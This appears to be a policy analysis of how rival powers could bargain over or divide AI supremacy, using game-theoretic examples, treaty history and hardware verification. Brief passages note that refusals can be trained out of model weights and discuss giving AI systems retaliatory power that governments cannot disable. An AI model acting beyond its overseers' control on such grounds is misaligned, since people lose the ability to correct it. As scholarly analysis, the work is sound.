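If rivals cannot divide AI supremacy, own it jointly or build one system that serves them both, one might still yield it to the other in exchange for something else. The simplest exchange is a side payment, money or another good given to the side that yields. Suppose the prize in Powell's example must go whole to A. War is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Without a war the prize keeps its full value of 1, so A could take it and pay B anything between 0.32 and 0.52, and both would do better than by fighting. That range is 0.2 wide, the same as if they could split the prize.

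However, a payment works only if B values it enough, and extra money usually matters less to a government the more it already has. If B would value even an unlimited sum at only 0.3 of the prize, money could not persuade it to give up a war worth 0.32 to it, and A would have to offer something B wanted more. A government that expected to lose its independence along with the AI race might well value money this little.

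### Trading one dispute for another

Issue linkage means settling several disputes together, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. If the two sides care most about different issues, adding a second issue can create a deal that both prefer to conflict, even where the first issue alone allowed none.

Suppose A and B disagree about who will lead in AI and about a regional dispute, and neither issue can be split. A values the AI lead at 80 and getting its way in the region at 20, while B values them at 40 and 60. Fighting over either issue gives each side an even chance of winning and costs each side 5. On AI alone, fighting is worth 35 to A and 15 to B, so neither will give up the lead for nothing. The same is true of the regional dispute, where fighting is worth 5 to A and 25 to B. But if A takes the AI lead and B gets its way in the region, A has 80 and B has 60, while fighting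 over both would be worth only 40 to each.

If B shared A's priorities, the region would be worth only 20 to B, and B would rather fight. Linkage therefore helps least when both governments believe AI will decide everything else, because no other issue is then worth much by comparison.

Linking issues can also discourage cheating. *Linkage Politics* models states that punish a broken promise on one issue by ending cooperation on another. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating on an AI agreement and lose 8 in future cooperation on AI, while cheating on a trade agreement would gain it 1 and lose it 5. If the agreements were separate, the state would cheat on AI and keep its word on trade. If cheating on either ended both, it would gain at most 11 and lose 13, so it would keep its word on both. If cheating on AI brought 20 instead of 10, the threat of also losing the trade agreement would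 not be enough to stop it.

### Evidence from alliance negotiations

The best evidence that linkage works comes from *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), by the political scientist Paul Poast. Historians mostly record treaties that states signed, so a study of treaties alone cannot show whether an offer of trade made agreement more likely. Poast added data on European alliance negotiations that failed, then used matching to compare negotiations that included a trade offer with otherwise similar ones that did not.

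Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that between 1860 and 1945 an offer of economic cooperation raised the probability of an alliance agreement by 36 percentage points. But Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found that trade offers had no positive effect between 1815 and 1859, so the benefit seems to depend on the period.

The dissertation also examines whether linked agreements last by looking at buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought each other. These states are risky allies because an invader is likely to cross them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those with other alliances, and their allies took advantage of them less often.

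Matching cannot remove every difference between the cases. Governments keen on an alliance may have been more willing to offer trade, and an ally that valued a buffer state may have been more willing both to trade with it and to defend it. The comparison with AI is also loose, because these governments were negotiating to fight on the same side, not asking a rival to accept permanent inferiority.

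Trade talks are a second, more modest case. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) studies American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over agriculture, where farmers usually resist foreign competition. Davis argues that adding other issues to the talks raises the stakes enough to overcome opposition at home, and that international institutions make the link between issues more credible.

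### What a government might accept, and what it would not sell

A leader in AI could offer a rival several things in return for restraint:

| Offer | Why the rival might want it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial assurances | They would ease fears that are older than the AI race | A later government could abandon them |
| Market access | Export income would begin at once | Tariffs could return within weeks |
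| Use of advanced models | The rival would gain much of the science without paying to develop it | The supplier could end access in a day |
| Defensive technology, such as vaccines or missile warning systems | It would limit the harm that anyone could do to the rival | It might contain hidden weaknesses, and some defences also help an attacker |

Territorial assurances may be the most valuable of these offers, but they often affect countries outside the deal. China might slow its AI programme in exchange for an American promise not to defend Taiwan. Taiwan would suffer most from that promise, and Japan and South Korea would have reason to doubt American promises to them.

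Some things probably can't be traded for anything else. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give up its nuclear deterrent or let a foreign government choose its leaders. A state that agreed to hold back in the AI race would also be unwise to dismiss its AI researchers and scrap its chips, because the leader might keep compensating it only while it could threaten to start racing again. In their GovAI report on benefit sharing, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared AI benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. A state that had traded away its ability to race would be easy to pressure in this way.

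### Deals made before anyone knows who will lead

A side payment is easier to agree on if neither government knows which of them will be paying. In Forethought's example of a deal between the United States and China, the winner of the race ends with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If supremacy cannot be split, an even split of resources requires the winner to give the loser 4,999 units, so agreeing to it in advance in effect insures each government against defeat.

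On Forethought's logarithmic scale, 1 unit has a value of 0 and 10,000 units have a value of 4. If the United States has a probability p of winning the race, its expected value from racing is 4p. It prefers a guaranteed 5,000 units, which have a value of 3.7, unless p is above about 92 per cent. China makes the same calculation with a probability of 1 − p, so both accept an even split as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

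A deal is still possible outside that range, but it has to be lopsided. The surplus in the table is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives the least it would accept.

| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90 per cent | 3,980 | 2.5 | 6,020 |
| 95 per cent | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,690 |
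| 99 per cent | 9,120 | 1.1 | 880 |

The surplus tends to shrink as a leader emerges. It would grow if the odds moved back towards even, but on average it still falls. Suppose the American chance is 90 per cent today and is equally likely to be 85 or 95 per cent next year. The surplus would be about 7,480 at 85 per cent and 3,690 at 95 per cent, an average of 5,590, which is less than today's 6,020.

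Forethought concludes that both powers should want to sign early, although the leader may need persuading. If they always divided the surplus equally, signing today would give the United States about 6,990 units and China 3,010. Waiting a year would be worth as much to the United States as a guaranteed 7,140, because its bargaining position would probably improve, but only 2,630 to China. China could therefore offer the United States an extra 200 units to sign now. Both would gain by avoiding the risk of worse terms, even though the 10,000 units would still exist next year.

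Forethought assumes that the two governments agree on the odds, but a deal is still possible if both are considerably overconfident. If each thought it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would insist on 3,980 units, or 7,960 in total, and there would be enough for both. If each put its chance at 95 per cent, they would insist on 12,620 units in total, and no deal would be possible.

The result depends much more on how governments value resources. If doubling a government's resources always doubles their value to it, an even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is worth 5,000.5, slightly more than the 5,000 from an even split. Neither side would then gain from a deal unless the race itself was destructive. If racing destroyed a fifth of the prize, through war or accidents, an even gamble would be worth about 4,000, and both sides would accept an even split as long as each had a chance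 of winning between about 38 and 62 per cent, a much narrower range than 8 to 92 per cent.

A government that cares only about rank is harder still to satisfy. If two such governments valued supremacy at 1, defeat at 0 and parity at 0.9, each would accept parity unless its chance of winning exceeded 90 per cent. If they valued parity at only 0.3, both would rather race at even odds. Unequal deals would not help, because the side with the smaller share would consider itself defeated whether it held 49 per cent or 1 per cent.

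Governments could also agree on payments before they know how large the prize will be. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob are equally likely to end up with 100 units each or 10 units each. Annie values resources in proportion to their amount, but Bob is cautious. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the prize is large, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if it is small. Annie can then expect 66 units on average, up from 55. Bob's prospects become worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6. Two powers could make the same kind of trade if one mainly wanted to avoid poverty and the other was willing to gamble on enormous growth.

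### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also offer its rival technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the lagging state stops its own research and the leader shares some of its discoveries in return. The lagging state gives up any chance of being first to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation.

In each round of the model, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery is useful in itself, and any one might turn out to be the breakthrough. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends and both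 states go back to acting as they would have without it.

The leader can be certain of coming first. The laggard pays nothing for research and gets a steady supply of useful technology that the leader has already tested. Both benefit from fewer accidents.

Whether the states make this bargain depends on how many discoveries separate them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, losing the race harms a state four times as much in every later round as winning would benefit it.

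| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race, because it might win | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 | Willing to stop | Willing to share | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Willing to stop | Prefers to race, because it will probably win anyway | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If they are less valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind may give up without being paid. If they are very valuable, the rivals cannot reach a bargain, whatever the gap between them.

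High stakes can make the bargain easier. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in their model, the leader refused to share whatever the size of its lead, because it no longer feared defeat enough to share in exchange for certainty. But higher stakes also make a close laggard keener to race, which limits the effect.

The same model suggests why sharing technology can work where paying cash fails. If the leader pays the laggard to stop researching, the gap between them widens until the laggard is too far behind to threaten anything, and the leader stops paying. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before it happens. The leader can foresee that too, so it stops paying even earlier. This reasoning repeats for each earlier payment, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to return to the race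 remains credible. However, cash works in some cases where technology does not, and technology can strengthen the receiver.

Stafford and Trager also tested versions of the model in which one side could cheat in secret. Some bargains failed, but others survived because secret research would still cost money and might cause an accident that revealed it. The model is harder to apply to real countries because nobody knows how many discoveries separate the United States from China, or how to count them. Stafford and Trager suggest that, instead of counting discoveries, the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date.

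One historical example of such a trade is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without such weapons objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. Today about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them. But other things also discouraged proliferation, including American promises to protect allies, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also didn't change the balance between the two superpowers, so a similar AI bargain might suit Brazil or Indonesia better than China.

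The model assumes that once a state reaches transformative AI, neither side can make further moves, and the loser keeps the benefits of everything it has received. This assumption is especially convenient, since a real winner might take those benefits away.

### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine made a trade of this general kind in 1994. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, more than Britain, France and China had combined. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Ukraine, describes how Ukraine agreed to send them all to Russia. Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the agreement in Moscow on 14 January.

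| What Ukraine wanted | What it received | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the uranium in the strategic warheads | Russian fuel for its nuclear power stations | Russia delivered the fuel with minor delays |
| The value of the uranium in smaller weapons it had already returned | Cancellation of $400–520 million of debt to Russia | A late dispute almost stopped the last shipments, but the two sides settled it |
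| Help with the cost of dismantling missiles and bombers | At least $175 million from the United States | Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001 |
| Protection from attack | Written assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |

Officials at the time valued Ukraine's share of the uranium at about $1 billion, according to Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament*.

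Russia and Ukraine exchanged reactor fuel for nuclear warheads in stages. Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Russia would first supply 100 tons of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads, both within ten months. Ukrainian monitors could watch Russia dismantle the warheads. If the fuel had stopped coming, Ukraine could have stopped the trains carrying warheads to Russia. It no longer had that option once the last warheads had left, by June 1996.

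The security assurances had no such mechanism. The United States refused Ukraine's request for a treaty. American negotiators insisted on "assurance" rather than "guarantee", and read the distinction into the record because Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both. The signatories promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but promised to seek help from the UN Security Council only if an attack involved nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto that help. Russia also promised not to use economic coercion, yet imposed trade sanctions in 2013 to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* notes that Ukraine did not invoke the assurances even then. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) judges that the other signatories did too little to stop Russia when it broke the assurances by force.

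Ukraine still had reasons to give up the weapons. Many of the missiles were near the end of their service life, and Ukraine could hardly afford to maintain them. American officials understood that a launch needed orders from both the Russian and Ukrainian presidents, and Russia had removed the firing devices from warheads in storage. Keeping the arsenal could have left Ukraine isolated from the West and in a crisis with Russia. Pifer, writing three years before Russia annexed Crimea, adds that few people in the early 1990s expected a major war.

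Under these conditions, Ukraine accepted little in return for the warheads. A state close to superintelligence would be selling something whose value was rising, so it would ask for much more. It would also need better protection than Ukraine got, because the buyer might become far stronger than Russia ever was.

### When the winner can take the payment back

If the leader pays the laggard everything before the race is over, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the leader promises to pay afterwards, it may no longer have any reason to pay by then. Exchanging a little at a time solves this problem only while each side still has something the other wants.

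Suppose B lets A win in return for a yearly payment, but A will gain a decisive strategic advantage in five years and then stop paying. War would be worth 0.32 a year to B indefinitely. If B values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, A would have to pay 0.78 a year for the first five years to match that. If B is more patient and values each year's income at 97 per cent of the previous year's, A would have to pay 2.27 a year, more than twice the yearly value of the whole prize. A government that cares more about the distant future is therefore harder to buy off, even though patience usually helps states to cooperate.

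Some payments are safe because the receiver uses them up. Russia could not take back fuel that Ukrainian reactors had burned, and a leader in AI could not take back a vaccine that had protected people. But such goods cannot secure a country's future. Land, factories and shares in AI companies would last longer, but a winner with overwhelming power could seize them. The loser could keep them only if it could still defend itself, for example with nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Side payments are therefore most reliable where Fearon is right and the AI lead is not decisive, which is also where the loser needs compensation least.

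Deals made before the leader is known have the same weakness. In Forethought's example, the winner would have 10,000 units if it broke the deal and about half that if it kept it. Signing a deal that left both sides free to race would carry no risk, because a loser would be no worse off than without a deal if the winner refused to share. Signing is riskier if it means holding back. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a race, and a state that holds back while its rival cheats ends up with 1 unit. A state that values resources logarithmically should sign only if it thinks there is at least a 54 per cent chance that its rival will keep the deal. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, and racing would destroy a fifth of the prize, it needs to be about 80 per cent sure.

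## What could make a division hold as power shifts

A state that doubts its rival's honesty might still sign a deal if something else held the rival to it. Some proposals would punish a winner that broke its word or take away its means of attack, and others would keep either side from winning. Each has to work against a state that may be far stronger than it was when it signed.

### How large a penalty has to be

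In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest sort the costs that a leading state could accept to reassure its rival.

| Kind of cost | Example | When the state pays | Could it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if large enough |
| Sunk cost | Money it can't recover | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Yearly spending on research into AI that follows rules | Later, whatever it does | No |
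| Reducible cost | A deposit | At once, but it gets the money back if it keeps its word | Yes, if large enough |

In the paper's formal appendix, as in the game described earlier, a promise binds an aggressive leader only if m, the penalty for breaking it, is at least as large as VD, the leader's gain from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage.

If VD and the penalty are both 100, aggressive and restrained leaders make the same promise and both keep it, so the rival never learns which kind of leader it faces but doesn't need to. A promise that revealed the leader's intentions would need a larger penalty, because an aggressive leader would have to prefer a preventive war to making the promise. If each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, the penalty has to be at least 120. The leader must also expect to lose at least 20 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival might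 catch up, and few leaders would expect that.

Intentions can also change after the promise. A rival that would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being dominated should hold back only while it thinks the risk of domination is below 20 per cent. If each new government had a 5 per cent chance of turning aggressive, the total risk would pass 20 per cent with the fifth government. But this calculation holds only if an aggressive government would break the promise, and a penalty above VD would restrain that government too. Changes of government are therefore most dangerous when the penalty was already too small, or when new leaders see more to gain from domination than the old ones did.

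The penalty for breaking a public promise is usually small, and Patell and Guest suggest that American law could raise it. Congress could require consultation before any first strike, and could stop the Defense Department from sharing the details of AI-derived weapons with only a few members of Congress. Such laws would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but a strike by AI-controlled weapons might be over in a day and involve no troops. These laws could slow down an impulsive president, but China would still be relying on American politics for its safety.

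### Deposits and automatic penalties

In escrow, a third party holds an asset and returns it only if the depositor keeps its word. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing something the owner can still use, such as AI chips. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it did not control and run them remotely. If it attacked its rival, the host could destroy them. Chips might also hold their value better than cash in an economy that AI was making much richer, although the United States would have to keep adding new ones.

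A state strong enough to dominate its rival might be able to retake its deposit by force. If it would succeed with probability q, the expected penalty from a deposit worth m is only (1 − q)m. To restrain a leader that would gain 100 from domination, the deposit must be worth 200 if q is 0.5 and 1,000 if q is 0.9. If the leader is certain to recover its deposit, no deposit is large enough. The host can lower q by destroying the chips as soon as an attack begins, which forces the attacker to strike its rival and the host at the same moment.

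A penalty could also be automatic. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike might cut power to American military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule. If a party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

A false alarm could trigger automatic penalties, and an enemy might forge evidence of a strike to cripple the United States. A system with a 1 per cent chance of triggering by mistake each year would have a 26 per cent chance of doing so within 30 years. An override would reduce these risks, but a state with a decisive advantage could use it to escape punishment. Such a state could also build data centres that the system did not cover.

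### Removing the option to attack

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make domination difficult or impossible, not just expensive. A state could build AI that lacks the skills needed for domination, such as designing decisive weapons, or AI that has those skills but refuses to use them to dominate.

A modest first step would be for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how their AI should behave. Developers can train a model to follow a specification, but users still find ways around the rules, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. The rule might still be worth having as a public signal, but a rival could treat it as a guarantee only if it knew that every powerful American model followed the rule, that nobody had altered any of them,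 and that no secret model existed.

Even a model that perfectly obeyed its rules might not be enough. An AI that refused to design weapons could still invent a material or a manufacturing method that made weapons much better. It could also help build a successor that had no such rule. One possible solution to the successor problem is for each model to refuse to help build a new one without the same guarantee. But that would make mistakes in the original rule very hard to correct, and people could use the same technique to make bad rules permanent.

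Restrictions could be built into the weapons themselves. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of a country's arsenal, or it could attack with the rest. They would also have to identify attacks correctly, even though their owner might fake an attack on itself to unlock them and an enemy might disguise a real one. A geographical limit is easier to enforce, because a missile that disables itself over foreign territory only has to determine its location.

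After a shift in power, active shields would last about as long as the stronger side took to replace them. That might be years with today's arms industry, but much less with automated design and manufacturing. The shields' main value could be to give the weaker side warning, if it could see the replacements being built and still had the means to respond.

### Growing in step

Forethought starts from the other end and asks how two powers could prevent either from gaining a decisive advantage. Both would grow in proportion, keeping roughly the balance they agreed on at the start, and each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. Forethought gives three conditions for this to work:

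- Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
- Growth is balanced so that no single breach can be decisive.
- Both sides care enough about future cooperation to give up a one-time gain.

Suppose two states divide an income of 1 a year equally. A state that breaks the deal gets 0.7 in the first year, but then both states arm themselves and each keeps only 0.4 a year. If a state values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, it would gain 0.2 immediately by cheating but lose future income worth 0.9 to it today, so it keeps the deal. It would cheat only if it valued each year's income at less than two thirds of the previous year's.

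Suppose that a breach might be decisive and give the cheat the whole income from the second year onwards. At the same 90 per cent, cheating is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 13 per cent. Patience protects the deal against small temptations, but more of it helps very little against a prize this large. Even a state that cared about the distant future as much as the present would cheat if the chance were above one in six.

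The faster AI improves, the sooner each side has to notice a breach. Suppose two rivals start level and both double their capabilities every year. If one secretly doubles twice as fast for a month, it ends the month with 51 per cent of their combined capabilities. If both normally double every month, the same month of cheating leaves it with 67 per cent.

Both sides might also have to stay vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each side could still destroy the other, which made cheating less attractive. Rivals in AI could similarly leave each other some means of disabling their data centres, at least at first. Forethought acknowledges that the balance might still be too fragile, because one side could secretly build up the technologies it needed to break away.

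A shorter agreement would require less trust. The two powers could divide only the resources they expected to use within 20 years, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. But whichever side was stronger when the agreement ended would get a better deal in the next one. Both would have reason to race for the stronger position as the end date approached, and the agreement might collapse before it expired.

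### Chips that enforce a limit

Rivals could use hardware to monitor some of each other's AI development. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how their owner uses them. The processor could confirm roughly where a chip was, or enforce a limit on the total computation used to train a model, without revealing the owner's secrets. Either the owner or a quorum of states could set the rules. If both rivals had to agree to any change, neither could raise its own limit alone, even if it later had a reason to.

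A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers both "balance of power guarantees", which would keep one country's AI from getting far ahead of another's, and "sovereignty guarantees", which would protect the weaker country even if its rival did get ahead. A balance of power guarantee seems easier to enforce with a chip, because a chip can count calculations more easily than it can detect a plan for conquest.

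This hardware is not ready. According to the 2025 proposal, several technical problems remain unsolved, and early versions will probably be less secure and support only simpler rules. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that development might still take "several years". An agreement signed before the hardware is ready would have to rely on other ways of counting and inspecting chips.

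States would also have to account for the ordinary chips they already owned. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year and every new chip had the enclosure, ordinary chips would make up only a ninth of the total after two years. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, those old chips could by then do work that would take 36 times as many chips today.

Most of the guarded chips would presumably be on the territory of the state they were meant to restrain. A government that wanted to break the agreement would have its best engineers, and perhaps its best AI, trying to break into the enclosures. The hardware would therefore have to stop a state from gaining a decisive advantage, because it could hardly restrain one that already had it.

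### AI negotiators that can bind themselves

In Powell's example, A attacks because B cannot credibly promise to keep handing over half of the income once B is strong enough to demand more. Advanced AI systems might be able to make such a promise believable by letting the other side verify the rules that govern their decisions.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that can make such commitments before they bargain. The commitments can be conditional. An agent might demand everything if it could prove that the other would give way, and otherwise insist on at least half. It could also commit in stages, perhaps by binding its successor to bargain impartially and leaving the exact terms until it knows more.

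Bargaining can fail if both sides commit too early. War is worth 0.48 of the prize to A and 0.32 to B, so both would prefer many splits to war. But suppose A's negotiator binds itself to take no less than 0.65 while B's binds itself to take no less than 0.45. The demands add up to 1.1, more than the whole prize, and the two sides end up in a war that neither wanted. Each side is tempted to bind itself first because the other must then give way or fight. A negotiator might respond by refusing to find out what its opponent has committed to, so that the opponent gains nothing by moving first. If both do this, they may discover that their demands clash only when neither can back down.

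A fallback clause could prevent this. Each negotiator could hold to its demand unless the two demands proved incompatible, in which case both would accept 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B. They would have to agree on the clause before committing to anything else, and they might bargain over its terms too.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and leaves out the choices of the people who build the AI. Those are large assumptions for a deal between governments, because even if B's negotiator cannot break its word, B's government could switch it off and appoint another. To prevent that, Forethought suggests giving AI systems power, such as the authority to retaliate against a breach or to damage their own country if its government broke the deal. These systems could answer a small violation with a small response, unlike the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation. The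 rival would still have to check that the systems worked as described and that their builders had left themselves no way to disable them.

Forethought also suggests a jointly built, AI-controlled military force that would enforce the agreement against both sides. It could survive a shift in power if it remained stronger than either side. But capturing it would then be worth more than anything in the original dispute, and the two powers would face the same problems controlling it as they would with a jointly owned AI project.

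### Inspections that expose a state to attack

Most of these mechanisms need inspections, which can shift the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to check. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the rival would rather use what it learns to attack than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection meets both requirements.

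Suppose again that war would destroy 0.2 of the prize and that A would win with probability 0.6. B could gain 0.95 of the prize by secretly developing a decisive weapon, but A would attack if it caught B trying.

| Inspections | Chance of catching B | A's chance of winning a war | Most that A would leave B without attacking | Least that B would accept and stay honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 50 per cent | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
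| Declared sites | 60 per cent | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Anywhere, at any time | 90 per cent | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

None of these arrangements works. With satellites or visits to declared sites, B is too likely to get away with cheating. Inspectors who could go anywhere would deter B from cheating, but they would learn so much that war would be worth 0.72 to A, leaving at most 0.28 for B. B would do better to keep the inspectors out and fight, which is worth 0.32 to B. If the same inspections raised A's chance of winning only to 0.65, any share for B between 0.35 and 0.48 would satisfy both sides.

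Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military use, even when one side could quickly build a decisive weapon. Such inspections could be as thorough as the rivals liked. This is encouraging for AI only if someone can design inspections that reveal so little.

Iraq shows how badly inspections can go when they also threaten a leader's safety. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to the security office that had hidden Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes, but that office also protected Saddam himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it was still hiding weapons.

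The United States and the Soviet Union did better in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised their own country could not accept them on its territory. They later proposed access to a single factory, where a sensor could identify banned missiles as they left but would not reveal the design of permitted ones.

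Computing power may be closer to the Iraqi case. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one data centre may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military research. Records that prove a training run stayed below a limit could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do secret work. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but it would also help spies draw conclusions from the same records, including old ones. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether the inspected state has complied and let that state check what else they have recorded. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, which is a long way from doing so against a hostile government.

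Inspectors also have to be quick. As Daley notes, catching a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning. A leader that expects its advantage to last also has little reason to let inspectors in.

### When guarding a division costs more than fighting

If inspections and promises are not enough, each side can protect its own share. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), proposes combining promises not to attack with efforts to keep pace in AI, disperse and harden data centres, and preserve the ability to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also recommend resilience rather than a race to win. This approach requires less trust than most of the others. Mazarr's version depends on AI power arriving in many small, uneven steps, so that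 no single step gives either side complete dominance.

Protection of this kind costs money every year, whereas a war might end the need for it. Powell compares the two costs. Let d be the share of income that war would destroy and g the share that the two states together spend on guarding the division. Let e be the difference between a state's chance of winning when it prepares and attacks and its chance when its rival does. If both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when:

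d < g + (1 − d)e

Suppose two equal states each have an income of 0.5 a year and spend 0.07 on defence, leaving 0.43. War would destroy 0.2 of their combined income, and the winner would take the remaining 0.8. If attacking gave no advantage, each would have an even chance of winning and could expect 0.40 a year from war, so both would keep the peace. But if an attacker wins 55 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, and each state would rather attack than go on paying for defence. They would be better off still if both could disarm and keep 0.5 each, but neither can trust the other to disarm.

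AI could raise or lower these numbers. If growth made both countries ten times richer and defence cost no more than before, g would fall to a tenth of its former level. If each side had to match every advance in the other's AI, g might rise even as their incomes grew. A deterrent that stays secure without constant improvement, such as submarines that nobody can find, would make a division much cheaper to maintain.

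Borrowing to arm can make peace worth less to rivals than war. Slantchev's *Borrowed Power* (2012) starts from the fact that governments usually repay their war debts after peace or victory but often repudiate them after defeat. Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 1 a year, and each owes 0.25 a year on money it borrowed to arm itself. If they keep the peace, both repay, which leaves 0.5 to share. If they fight a war that destroys 0.2, the winner keeps 0.55 after repaying its debt, and the loser gets nothing and repays nothing. At even odds, each side can expect 0.275 from war but only 0.25 from an equal split. Slantchev finds that states may borrow this much even when they know it will make a settlement impossible.

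Coe and Dalton (2023) estimate that between 1960 and 2008 arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war. This suggests that governments will often pay to guard an uneasy peace for decades. It does not show that more fighting would have been cheaper, because the weapons may have prevented far worse wars. In that period, however, the nuclear powers could retaliate after an attack, and a division of AI power might have to last without that protection.
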